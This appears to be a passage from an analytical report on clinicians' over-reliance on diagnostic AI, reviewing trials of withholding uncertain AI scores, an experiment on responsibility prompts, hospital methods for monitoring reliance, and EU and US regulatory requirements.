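In 2023, Wang and colleagues used data on how clinicians had responded to AI output to derive a rule for when to hide it. They asked 40 clinicians to diagnose ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans with and without AI, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

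The screen colour-coded the AI's confidence, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence answers. When the AI was wrong, clinicians still gave up about a quarter of their correct diagnoses. The AI misled them more often than it corrected them mainly on scans where the screen showed 25% confidence. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed thought the AI had misled them. These results are a good argument for hiding doubtful output instead of labelling it.

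Wang and colleagues then fitted one curve for the chance that seeing a given AI score would lead a clinician to correct an error, and another for the chance that it would mislead them. Scores between 0.10 and 0.88 were more likely to mislead, so their rule hides them. This hid the scores for 16 of the 200 scans and left the other 92% visible. The range differed between groups of clinicians, so a hospital could adjust the rule to its own staff.

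| Out of 8,000 diagnoses with AI | All output shown | Output hidden on 16 scans (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis changed to wrong after wrong advice | 132 | 77 |
| Wrong diagnosis changed to right after right advice | 833 | 806 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

The rule removed 42% of the harmful switches and 3% of the helpful ones. Accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 96.7%, because harmful switches were already rare. Even this gain may be an overestimate, since the researchers used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate its benefit.

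Wang and colleagues simulated the rule and did not test it with clinicians. For the 16 scans, they substituted the diagnosis that each clinician had made in the round without AI. This assumes that when an AI that clinicians normally use gives no output, they will decide as if it did not exist. Most simulations of selective prediction make the same assumption, including when the software tells the clinician that it is abstaining.

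### What clinicians did when the AI abstained

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with acute respiratory failure, the condition they also used in their study of heat maps. It has three common causes, and a patient may have any combination of them or none. Each cause has a standard treatment (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD), so clinicians must make three decisions for each patient. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, and the software could hide one score while showing the other two.

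Each clinician worked through nine of 45 written cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. Before the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI score and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of the scores marked for hiding. Three of those six cases contained at least one such score.

The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was marked for hiding. The false negative rate is the share of patients with a disease whom clinicians did not treat (or diagnose) for it, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom clinicians treated (or diagnosed) for it.

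| | Clinician alone | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | | | |
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| Accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding wrong scores stopped clinicians from giving unnecessary treatments but did not stop them from omitting treatments that patients needed. The share of patients who missed a needed treatment was 11 points higher than when clinicians worked alone, a statistically significant difference. Treatment accuracy was 7 points lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in acute respiratory failure, for example when it delays antibiotics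 for a severe infection.

The results for diagnosis fit the assumption better. Diagnostic accuracy, the trial's prespecified main outcome, was within a point of the unaided level when wrong scores were withheld. Clinicians leaned towards "no disease", missing more diagnoses and raising fewer false alarms than when they worked alone, but the increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that withholding advice influences clinicians' decisions, but weaker evidence about how many patients would go untreated as a result.

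The unaided cases also always came first, so only the comparison between the two AI groups is randomised. Clinicians could have missed more treatments in the later cases because they were tired. However, when the AI's score was right, they missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases than in the unaided ones, though the AI's help may have masked some fatigue.

Jabbour and colleagues report a flaw in how the survey picked the three unaided cases. Some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it, and could have remembered their first answer. Excluding the second encounter did not affect the results, so the researchers kept all the responses.

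### Why clinicians may read abstention as absence

A clinician might see a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD and a deferral for pneumonia, and give only diuretics. She may have taken the missing score to mean that the AI found no pneumonia, or the visible score may have brought heart failure to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

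The researchers had tried to stop clinicians from reading a deferral as a clue to the tool's diagnosis. Clinicians in the deferral group could not continue the 20-minute survey until they had ticked a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Ticking the right box once was evidently a weak safeguard.

Reading a deferral as mild evidence against a disease was a bad inference in this trial, because nearly all the hidden scores were wrong and a patient with a hidden "unlikely" usually had the disease. The inference can be reasonable when software hides only middling scores, because a deferral then means that the score was not high.

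The effects seemed to differ between groups of clinicians, although the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

| | Treatment accuracy alone | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld | Change in false negative rate, withheld compared with alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% | +11 points |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% | +10 points |
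| Had used decision support at work (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% | +2 points |
| Had not (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% | +13 points |

Wrong scores hurt nurse practitioners and physician assistants most, and withholding them helped this group most. Clinicians who had used decision support before behaved almost exactly as the simulations assume. Perhaps they had learned not to infer anything from a missing score. They were also older than the other clinicians, and more of them were male and more were physicians. Being physicians is unlikely to explain the result, since physicians as a whole recovered only two points. If experience is the cause, the problem might fade as staff get used to a tool, but testing this would require a longer trial.

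### How accurately a real system would have to choose

The researchers marked 28 of the AI's 135 scores for hiding, and only about 11% of those were correct. They deliberately included a few correct scores to imitate an imperfect system. The 107 scores left on screen were 91% accurate. A threshold based on an AI's own confidence is unlikely to separate correct scores from wrong ones this well.

With this near-perfect selection, withholding scores improved overall accuracy. Treatment accuracy on the 107 other decisions was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighted by the number of decisions in each set, overall accuracy was about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the wrong ones withheld. Only one point of the two-point difference between showing every score and withholding the wrong ones comes from the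 withheld scores. The other comes from the scores that both groups saw, and may be due to chance.

The trial's figures also suggest roughly how accurately the scores to hide must be chosen. Hiding a wrong score raised treatment accuracy from 50% to 55%. Hiding a right score would lose the 5 percentage points that right scores added. If nothing else changed, withholding would improve accuracy overall as long as more than half of the hidden scores were wrong.

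But abstention may lower accuracy, as the gap between 62% and 55% suggests. If it lowers accuracy by 7 points wherever it appears, hiding a right score lowers it by 12 points in total, and about 71% of the hidden scores must be wrong for overall accuracy not to fall. In the example with 10,000 predictions, even the riskiest group was wrong only 60% of the time, so the best policy would be to hide nothing. The 7-point gap could be due to chance, so this calculation doesn't prove that such a system would fail, but it is a reason to measure the effect before installing one.

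### The case for showing uncertain answers

Economists object more generally that hiding a prediction throws away information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false while showing them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants' accuracy was lowest when the estimate was around 50% and rose ever more steeply as the estimate approached 0% or 100%.

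A curve of that shape favours showing people the AI's estimates. Suppose people are right 68% of the time when the AI's estimate is 30% or 70%, and 65% of the time when it is 50%. Hiding the estimates of 30% and 70% leaves people knowing only that the average is 50%, so their accuracy falls from 68% to 65%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the AI's estimate should be visible whenever a human makes the decision. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about by itself, hiding its estimates on the rest made almost no difference, because those estimates were uncertain and added little.

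The fact-checking experiment conflicts less with the clinical trial than it seems to, because its estimates were calibrated. Jabbour's team hid scores because they were wrong, and a wrong score that looks trustworthy does more harm than an accurate "about even". A hospital with a well-calibrated tool has little reason to hide its uncertain answers. Withholding is most appealing where calibration is poor, but there the software is also worst at identifying which answers to withhold.

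### Telling the clinician or leaving a blank

When software withholds an answer, it can display a notice saying so or show nothing. Bondi and colleagues compared the two by asking 198 lay participants to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each participant judged 80 photographs that the AI's rule had left to a human, each shown with one of four messages. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

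| Participants' accuracy | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | about 56% |

The figures in the last column follow from averages in the paper. Telling people that the AI had deferred helped, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and examined it more closely. Showing them the AI's prediction made them do worse, mainly on photographs the AI had got wrong. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts. There was also only one question per photograph, so when the AI deferred, the screen showed no other prediction that could distract people.

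No trial described here compared telling clinicians that the AI was deferring to them with showing them nothing. Jabbour and colleagues announced every deferral, so their results can't show whether silence would have left more or fewer patients untreated.

The objection to announcing a deferral is that clinicians may misread it or be unsettled by it. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, they rated cases as slightly harder with deferrals (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when working alone (1.17).

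Withholding advice without telling clinicians creates a worse problem, because they may misinterpret the missing output. If a tool normally gives a score for every patient, clinicians will notice a missing score but have to guess the reason. If the tool normally marks only suspicious findings, as mammography software does, a withheld mark looks like an all-clear. The Nottingham readers missed far more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked, and silent withholding would leave more cancers unmarked. Clinicians who never learn when the software abstained also can't find out which patients it handles badly.

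One way around the misreading is to hide all of a patient's scores whenever one is doubtful, so that no other score distracts the clinician. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, this would have removed another 41 scores, most of them right, and cut coverage from 79% to 49%. A less drastic option is to replace the deferral message with a question that the clinician must answer before ordering any treatment, such as "Does this patient have pneumonia?" This would turn the abstention into a forcing step, used only when the AI gives no advice.

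## Responsibility, hospital rules and monitoring

A hospital or vendor usually decides whether diagnostic software hides doubtful answers and what it shows instead, and the doctor using it can't change that setting. Hospitals also choose the tools, set the time available for checking them and decide who answers for mistakes. In a 2026 experiment, physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw prompts about responsibility while disagreeing with an AI, but the gain probably came mostly from accepting correct advice. Under current guidance, hospitals should test and monitor their AI tools, but the guidance includes much less on monitoring how clinicians respond to them.

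### What a hospital can change

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest X-rays. It first has to decide who may use the tool and for what. It might allow the tool for suspected pneumonia, where the AI is accurate and junior doctors often err, but not for rare lung diseases. The four zones in the section on AI literacy courses can guide such choices.

Staff may also use a tool for a task it was not built for. Triage software moves scans with urgent findings to the top of the queue, and a doctor may wrongly assume that a scan low in the queue is normal. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) address this in a preview version of their statement of good practice, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under it, practices should not use triage software for diagnosis unless they have made an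 informed decision to do so.

The hospital also sets the default workflow, including whether the AI's marks appear when a radiologist opens the image or only after she drafts her report. Staff preference is a poor basis for this choice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), cites a study in which AI marks drawn over the image did not improve radiologists' detection of lung nodules, even though radiologists often prefer this display.

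How much time clinicians have to check AI output depends on staffing. Suppose AI cuts the time per scan from seven minutes to five, saving a radiologist two hours on 60 scans. If her manager adds 24 scans to her list, she has no extra time to check the AI's output. If he adds 12, she has about 50 extra seconds per scan for checking. The AHRQ brief on diagnostic safety says that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing its output less carefully.

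### An experiment on responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to take less care when others share the responsibility. A doctor who thinks the AI's developer would share the blame for a wrong diagnosis might check the AI's answer less thoroughly. If she thinks she alone would take the blame, she might check more thoroughly, or reject good advice to protect herself.

Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 licensed physicians recruited through a Chinese online platform. Each physician read ten vignettes adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each one, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from the LLM GPT-5.2. Physicians could revise their first answer if the two diagnoses differed, and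 otherwise went on to the next case.

The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers were equally responsible. A third, "dynamic" group saw cues about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no instructions about responsibility.

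| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

The prompted physicians got about one more case in ten right than the control group, a gain that would matter if it carried over to patients. Accuracy fell under equal responsibility, which is compatible with diffusion of responsibility, but the fall could be due to chance. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they call diffusion only a plausible explanation.

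The result for full responsibility gives only limited support to Liu and Wu's suggestion that liability pressure alone may not overcome biases in judgement. A sentence on a screen creates no liability, and physicians in the control group may already have assumed that they would answer for their own diagnoses. The confidence interval also includes both a gain and a loss of nearly ten points.

### Where the gain probably came from

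The prompts could have raised accuracy by helping physicians reject wrong advice or by leading them to accept correct advice. Liu and Wu do not report how accurate GPT-5.2 was on the ten cases, or how accurate the physicians were when it was right and when it was wrong. Their other results suggest that more of the gain came from accepting correct advice.

Physicians could change their answers only when they disagreed with the AI. If the groups started out equally accurate, better resistance to wrong advice could explain the whole 12.5-point gain only if the control group had abandoned correct answers in at least 12.5% of all cases. In the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues, participants did so in 3.2% of cases. The prompted physicians also agreed with the AI more often than the control group and revised more of their diagnoses, as expected if they were accepting more good advice. Accepting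 more good advice would still help patients, but it would reduce under-reliance rather than over-reliance.

The equal-responsibility group's results complicate this explanation. These physicians also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more than the control group did, and they did not differ significantly from the prompted group on either measure. Yet their final accuracy was 22 points lower than the prompted group's. Perhaps the prompts helped physicians choose which advice to accept. The groups may also have differed from the start. Liu and Wu found no significant difference in initial accuracy, but with 24 physicians per group, they could have missed a gap of nearly ten points.

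Several features of the trial call for caution:

- **Open label.** Physicians knew what they had read about responsibility, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.
- **Registration.** Liu and Wu filed their plan on a preregistration site before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low and still advised readers to assess the claims carefully.
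- **Group sizes.** The researchers randomised 105 physicians and excluded nine who failed attention checks. The simple randomisation they describe would leave four groups of exactly 24 only about once in a thousand trials, so the platform may have filled a quota for each group.
- **Wording and timing.** The other two responsibility groups also saw prompts that matched their instructions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of what the prompts said from the effect of when they appeared.

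A further trial could compare a prompt about responsibility with a neutral one, such as "You and the AI disagree. Please look at the findings again." If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from the pause, as in other forcing steps. Neither prompt would help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because both appear only when the two disagree. Liu and Wu add that physicians might start to ignore the prompts over time.

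### The calibration score

Liu and Wu also conclude that the prompts made physicians' confidence match their accuracy better. Their calibration score is the absolute difference between confidence, rescaled to 0–1, and correctness, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A physician scores 0 on a case if she is fully confident and right, or has no confidence and is wrong.

The prompted group's score of 0.040 is implausibly good if it is an average of such differences. Physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 7, so each step is worth 0.167. To average 0.040, their ratings would have had to be exactly right on about three answers in four and only one step off on the rest. But these physicians got 28% of their diagnoses wrong, so they would have had to submit nearly all of those with one of the two lowest confidence ratings.

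The figures make more sense if the score is the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Assuming physicians were overconfident, average confidence would then be about 0.74 in the control group, 0.79 with full responsibility, 0.88 with equal responsibility and 0.76 with prompts. The prompted physicians would be about as confident as the control group, and their score would be better mainly because they got more cases right.

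A small gap between averages also does not show that physicians knew which of their diagnoses were doubtful. Similarly, a tool can be well calibrated while giving every patient the same score.

### Dividing responsibility in practice

A hospital can assign separate responsibilities to the clinician, the hospital and the vendor, rather than blaming the clinician for everything or splitting the blame in half. The clinician is responsible for how she used the evidence in front of her. The hospital is responsible for choosing, testing and setting up the tool, and for leaving clinicians enough time to check its output. The vendor supplies test results and gives notice of updates. If a radiologist misses a tumour because an update made the AI less sensitive, the hospital can ask who should have detected the change as well as why she missed the tumour.

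The preview of the ACR-SIIM practice parameter similarly holds both practices and their physicians responsible for care. It also says that the clinician who proposes a new tool should not sit on the group that reviews it, which is a useful guard against conflicts of interest. No trial described here has tested whether assigning duties this way changes reliance. The more certain benefit of assigning them is that someone has the job of finding problems that no single clinician could see.

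### What current guidance covers

*Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025) gives the most direct advice on over-reliance. AHRQ funded the brief but does not treat it as its official position. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers hospitals in general. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published it in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. The ACR and SIIM issued their practice parameter for imaging in May 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

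The table separates steps that an outsider could verify from more general advice.

| | Concrete steps | General advice | Content on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHRQ brief | Ask vendors for validation data and known failures, add AI categories to incident reports, and compare the tool's performance with the vendor's figures | Clinicians should develop a calibrated level of trust and proceed cautiously when information is missing | Train clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene |
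| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Name someone to lead AI use, assign responsibility for monitoring, test tools regularly, report safety events and train staff for their roles | Foster collaboration between human judgement and AI | A warning in the background section, with no step for measuring over-reliance |
| ACR-SIIM practice parameter (preview) | Set up a governance group that includes a physician, list all tools, test them on local data against targets set in advance and keep training logs | Users should clearly understand how the model works | Users must be qualified to read images without the AI, and practices "may also monitor" how often they override it |

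The rule that users must be qualified to read images without AI is the most relevant to over-reliance, although a qualification earned years ago doesn't show that a radiologist still has the skill. According to the American College of Radiology, the approved practice parameter covers governance, an inventory of tools, local testing before use and monitoring for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time.

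The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, warns of automation bias. But the warning alone does not give hospitals anything to implement or measure.

None of the three documents in the table includes a measured effect on how often clinicians follow wrong advice, so their training recommendations rest on the same uncertain evidence as AI literacy courses. Local testing has a clearer rationale, because it can reduce the number of wrong answers that clinicians see. If a tool is right 95% of the time in the vendor's tests but 88% of the time at a particular hospital, clinicians there will see 12 wrong answers per 100 patients instead of the expected five. A hospital that discovers this before buying the tool can avoid the extra errors without changing anyone's behaviour.

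Testing the AI alone still doesn't show how well clinicians perform with it. A tool can meet its accuracy target while its users overlook the cancers it misses, as the Nottingham readers did. The framework in *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) includes a limited trial of a radiology tool between offline testing and full use. That trial would be a good time to measure clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI.

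Hospitals don't have to follow most of this guidance. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that the Joint Commission has not made its recommendations a condition of accreditation. They add that courts may consult such guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care, and that a physician could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible. The ACR-SIIM preview warns against using its text as a legal standard.

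Cost is a further obstacle. Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues, and small hospitals may lack the experts to test a tool themselves. They report that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on local data and 44% had checked it for bias. They argue that a central body could do much of the testing once for everyone. That body could test the AI's accuracy, but over-reliance also depends on each hospital's staff and workflow, so hospitals would still need to do some measurement locally.

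In 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals, not for AI products. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas, which include governance, monitoring and training. A certificate can show that a hospital has a policy, but clinicians still need to know about it. Healthcare Dive reports that many providers say they are unaware of their organisation's AI policies.

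### Measuring reliance in routine work

A hospital can measure reliance in much the same way as researchers do:

1. The software records the clinician's first diagnosis before showing the AI's answer.
2. It stores the AI's answer, the version of the tool and exactly what appeared on the screen.
3. It records the clinician's final diagnosis.
4. Weeks or months later, staff add the true diagnosis from a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a review by specialists who have not seen the AI's answer.
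5. An analyst separates the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, and calculates how often clinicians changed their answers in each group.

The following hypothetical results are for 1,000 patients and an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| | AI right (950 patients) | AI wrong (50 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first answer right | 760 | 30 |
| Clinician's first answer wrong | 190 | 20 |
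| Changed from wrong to right | 133 | 0 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Final answer right | 893 | 18 |

Clinicians abandoned 12 of the 30 initially correct answers that the AI contradicted with wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 40%. They did not accept correct advice for 57 of the 190 patients they had initially got wrong, an under-reliance rate of 30%. Although the under-reliance rate was lower, it affected almost five times as many patients. Overall accuracy rose from 79% to 91%. A hospital that looked only at the over-reliance rate might add warnings that lead clinicians to reject even more good advice.

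#### Finding mistakes that everyone agreed on

The true diagnosis is the hardest information to obtain for monitoring. If the clinician and the AI both wrongly call a scan normal, the patient may have no further tests, and then nobody learns of the error. A hospital that investigates only disagreements between clinicians and the AI will miss these cases.

A hospital can estimate how often clinicians and the AI give the same wrong answer by reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agreed. Suppose that the clinician's final answer matched the AI's for 921 of 1,000 patients, and that 28 of these shared answers were wrong. Specialists who reviewed 300 of the 921 at random would expect to find about nine errors. Scaling up to all 921 gives an estimate of 28, but with so few errors in the sample, the plausible range is about 13 to 52.

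#### How many cases it takes

Over-reliance is slow to measure when the AI is good. In the example, the AI was wrong and the clinician had initially been right for only 30 of 1,000 patients. With 12 harmful changes among those 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 such patients, which means more than 12,000 patients in total.

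This makes the measure suitable for a department or a group of hospitals but not for ranking individual doctors. A radiologist who reads 1,000 scans a year with the AI would have too few relevant cases for a fair judgement.

Recording a first answer for every patient also takes time and is a forcing step, so it may change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. A hospital could record first answers for one patient in ten, chosen at random, but would then need ten times as many patients to reach the same precision.

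### Why an override rate misleads

It is much easier to count how often clinicians reject the AI's answer. The ACR-SIIM preview suggests using this figure to identify tools that are performing badly or users who need more training. The figure can prompt a closer look, but it does not measure over-reliance.

Suppose four departments each use a diagnostic AI on 2,000 patients, and the AI is right 95% of the time. In each department, clinicians override the AI for 100 patients and agree with it for the other 1,900. The table counts every override of a wrong answer as a right diagnosis.

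| Overrides when the AI was wrong | Overrides when the AI was right | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 95 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 95% | 90% |

In the first department, 95% agreement is right, because clinicians rejected every wrong answer and accepted every right one. In the third, clinicians overrode the AI as if at random and were less accurate than the 95% they would have reached by accepting every answer. Overriding improves on accepting everything only if more than half of the overrides are of wrong answers. In practice the share must be higher, because clinicians who reject a wrong answer don't always know the right one.

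Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 8% to 4% over a year, the AI may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking. A doctor with a high rate may distrust the AI, be good at spotting its errors or see unusual patients. Setting a target would make the rate even less informative, because clinicians could meet it by accepting or rejecting a few more answers without thinking about them.

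Agreement also doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone, because a clinician who agrees with it for 95% of patients may have reached the same diagnoses alone.

### Planted test cases

A hospital can get faster results by adding old cases with known diagnoses to clinicians' ordinary work, including some that the AI got wrong. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. For a radiologist, a planted case would be an earlier patient's scan, with the name removed and the AI's actual output beside it.

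A department of ten radiologists might run such a programme by having each radiologist read 16 planted scans a month, of which the AI got 12 right and four wrong. Half of each kind appear with the AI's output and half without it, in an order that varies between radiologists. After a year, the department has 240 readings with wrong advice and 240 unaided readings of the same scans. That is enough to be fairly sure of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 45%. The 1,440 readings of scans that the AI got right show how much its correct advice helps.

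At five minutes per scan, the 1,920 readings would take 160 hours of radiologists' time a year. The department would also need about 960 old scans with confirmed diagnoses to collect 48 errors by a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. Small hospitals could share a collection, provided they use the same version of the tool.

The most serious ethical risk is to real patients, so no hospital should deliberately show clinicians a wrong AI answer about someone who is waiting for treatment. The software must also intercept the report on a planted case before it enters a medical record or leads to a phone call to a ward. Even a safe programme delays real patients slightly, so an emergency department might pause it during busy periods.

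To be fair to staff, hospitals should also tell radiologists that the programme exists, but not which scans are planted, and show them the correct diagnosis soon after they read each one. Managers should use the results to improve training and settings, not to discipline individuals. Knowing about the programme may make staff more careful with every scan, so the results could underestimate over-reliance in hospitals without one. The extra care could help patients if it doesn't lead radiologists to reject good advice.

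A separate test session is safer and simpler, but people behave differently when they know they are being tested. A separate session may be the only option outside imaging and pathology, since a hospital can't place an invented patient in a doctor's clinic without the doctor noticing. No trial described here has tested the use of planted cases to monitor how clinicians use diagnostic AI.

### Incident reports

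Incident reports can reveal unexpected failures, such as an AI that reads a pacemaker as a tumour. The AHRQ brief recommends that hospitals define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their reporting systems and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also recommend sending confidential, de-identified reports to an independent organisation so that hospitals can learn from one another's mistakes.

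Incident reports will still miss much over-reliance, because a clinician who accepts a wrong answer doesn't know it is wrong. When the error comes to light months later, whoever writes the report may put "missed cancer" and leave out that the AI had shown the scan as clear. ECRI, a non-profit healthcare research organisation, ranks AI in diagnosis as its top patient safety concern for 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). ReachMD reports that ECRI considers it essential to document when AI informs a diagnosis. Logging this automatically would be more reliable than asking busy clinicians to record it.

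HIT Consultant reports that ECRI also found a "culture of blame" that discourages healthcare workers from reporting safety concerns and near misses. A policy that makes clinicians solely responsible for AI errors could make them more afraid to report, even if it also made them check more carefully.

A useful report would record the clinician's first impression, the AI's output, the final decision and how the error was discovered. Hospitals should also invite reports of correct AI warnings that clinicians dismissed, because a system that collects only the AI's mistakes will make under-reliance look rare. Neither type of report can be counted to give an error rate. A rise from five reports to 20 may mean that the tool got worse, that more people used it or that staff became more willing to report problems.

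### Acting on the results

A hospital's response should depend on the pattern of errors. If clinicians follow wrong advice mainly on one kind of case, such as scans from an older machine, the hospital can stop using the tool for those cases or ask the vendor to fix it. If they follow wrong advice on all kinds of cases, practice with real AI errors or a change in the order of work is more likely to help. If they mainly reject good advice, the hospital could show them how often the AI was right when they overrode it.

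The hospital should repeat the measurement after each change and each major software update. An update that raises the AI's accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, but if clinicians then catch 20% of them instead of 60%, four wrong answers per 100 patients still get through, the same as before.

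## Requirements set by law and device regulators

Most guidance on AI is optional for hospitals, but some rules bind them or the software's developers. EU and US rules are meant to limit over-reliance mainly by making sure clinicians can understand, check and override an AI's advice. None of the provisions described below explicitly requires a developer to show that clinicians notice when the advice is wrong. The main EU duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, and the US is about to drop a rule on information about predictive tools.

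| | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the product | Clinicians must be able to oversee and override the AI (from August 2028) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device |
| Information supplied with it | Instructions that cover the AI's accuracy and limits (from August 2028) | A duty to describe predictive tools in health-record software ends on 28 December 2026 |
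| Duties on the hospital | Support AI literacy (now), and assign competent people to oversee the AI (from August 2028) | None in these two sets of rules, which apply to developers |

### AI literacy in the EU

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all sectors, distinguishes providers from deployers. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the hospital.

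Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still take into account their staff's training and the people on whom they will use the AI.

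Under the new wording, a hospital that gave its radiologists a suitable course would probably comply even if half of them failed a test afterwards. Legislators made the change because they thought a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

The change probably has little direct effect on over-reliance, since no trial described here has shown that raising AI literacy makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice. But hospitals now have less legal reason to find out whether their courses work. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, must also recommend common objectives for AI literacy. It could use them to encourage practice with a tool's real errors instead of general lectures.

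### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes diagnostic AI (Gitau, 2026, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*). It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and stay aware of automation bias. The table lists the abilities that overseers must have under the version of Article 14 adopted in 2024, with examples of how a vendor might support each.

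| What the clinician must be able to do | What a vendor might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the AI's abilities and limits | Accuracy figures for different types of patient |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen or in the training material |
| Interpret the output correctly | A heat map or a confidence score |
| Disregard or override the output | A button for rejecting the AI's diagnosis |
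| Stop the system | An off switch |

A vendor could supply everything in the right-hand column without reducing over-reliance. For example, general warnings made no measurable difference to medical students, and heat maps did not help hospital clinicians recover from biased predictions. The effect of the requirements will depend largely on the technical standards that specify what vendors must do. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because those standards were late.

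Article 26 of the Act requires the hospital to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deskilling could make that competence hard to maintain, as Gitau warns in the case of pathologists. The Act does not specify how much time clinicians need for checking, although even a competent radiologist cannot oversee the system properly without time to look again.

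Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They could use these logs to measure over-reliance, but only if the logs also record the clinician's first answer and the true diagnosis. Six months may be too short for this, because a missed cancer can take longer to be discovered.

### When the EU duties will apply

The amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Many tools already in use will be exempt. A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until the vendor significantly changes the design.

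If a hospital buys a mammography tool in 2029 that has been on the market since 2027, the vendor does not have to meet Article 14 as long as the design is unchanged. If the vendor has retrained the AI on new images, Article 14 may apply, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but this deadline would cover public hospitals only if they count as public authorities.

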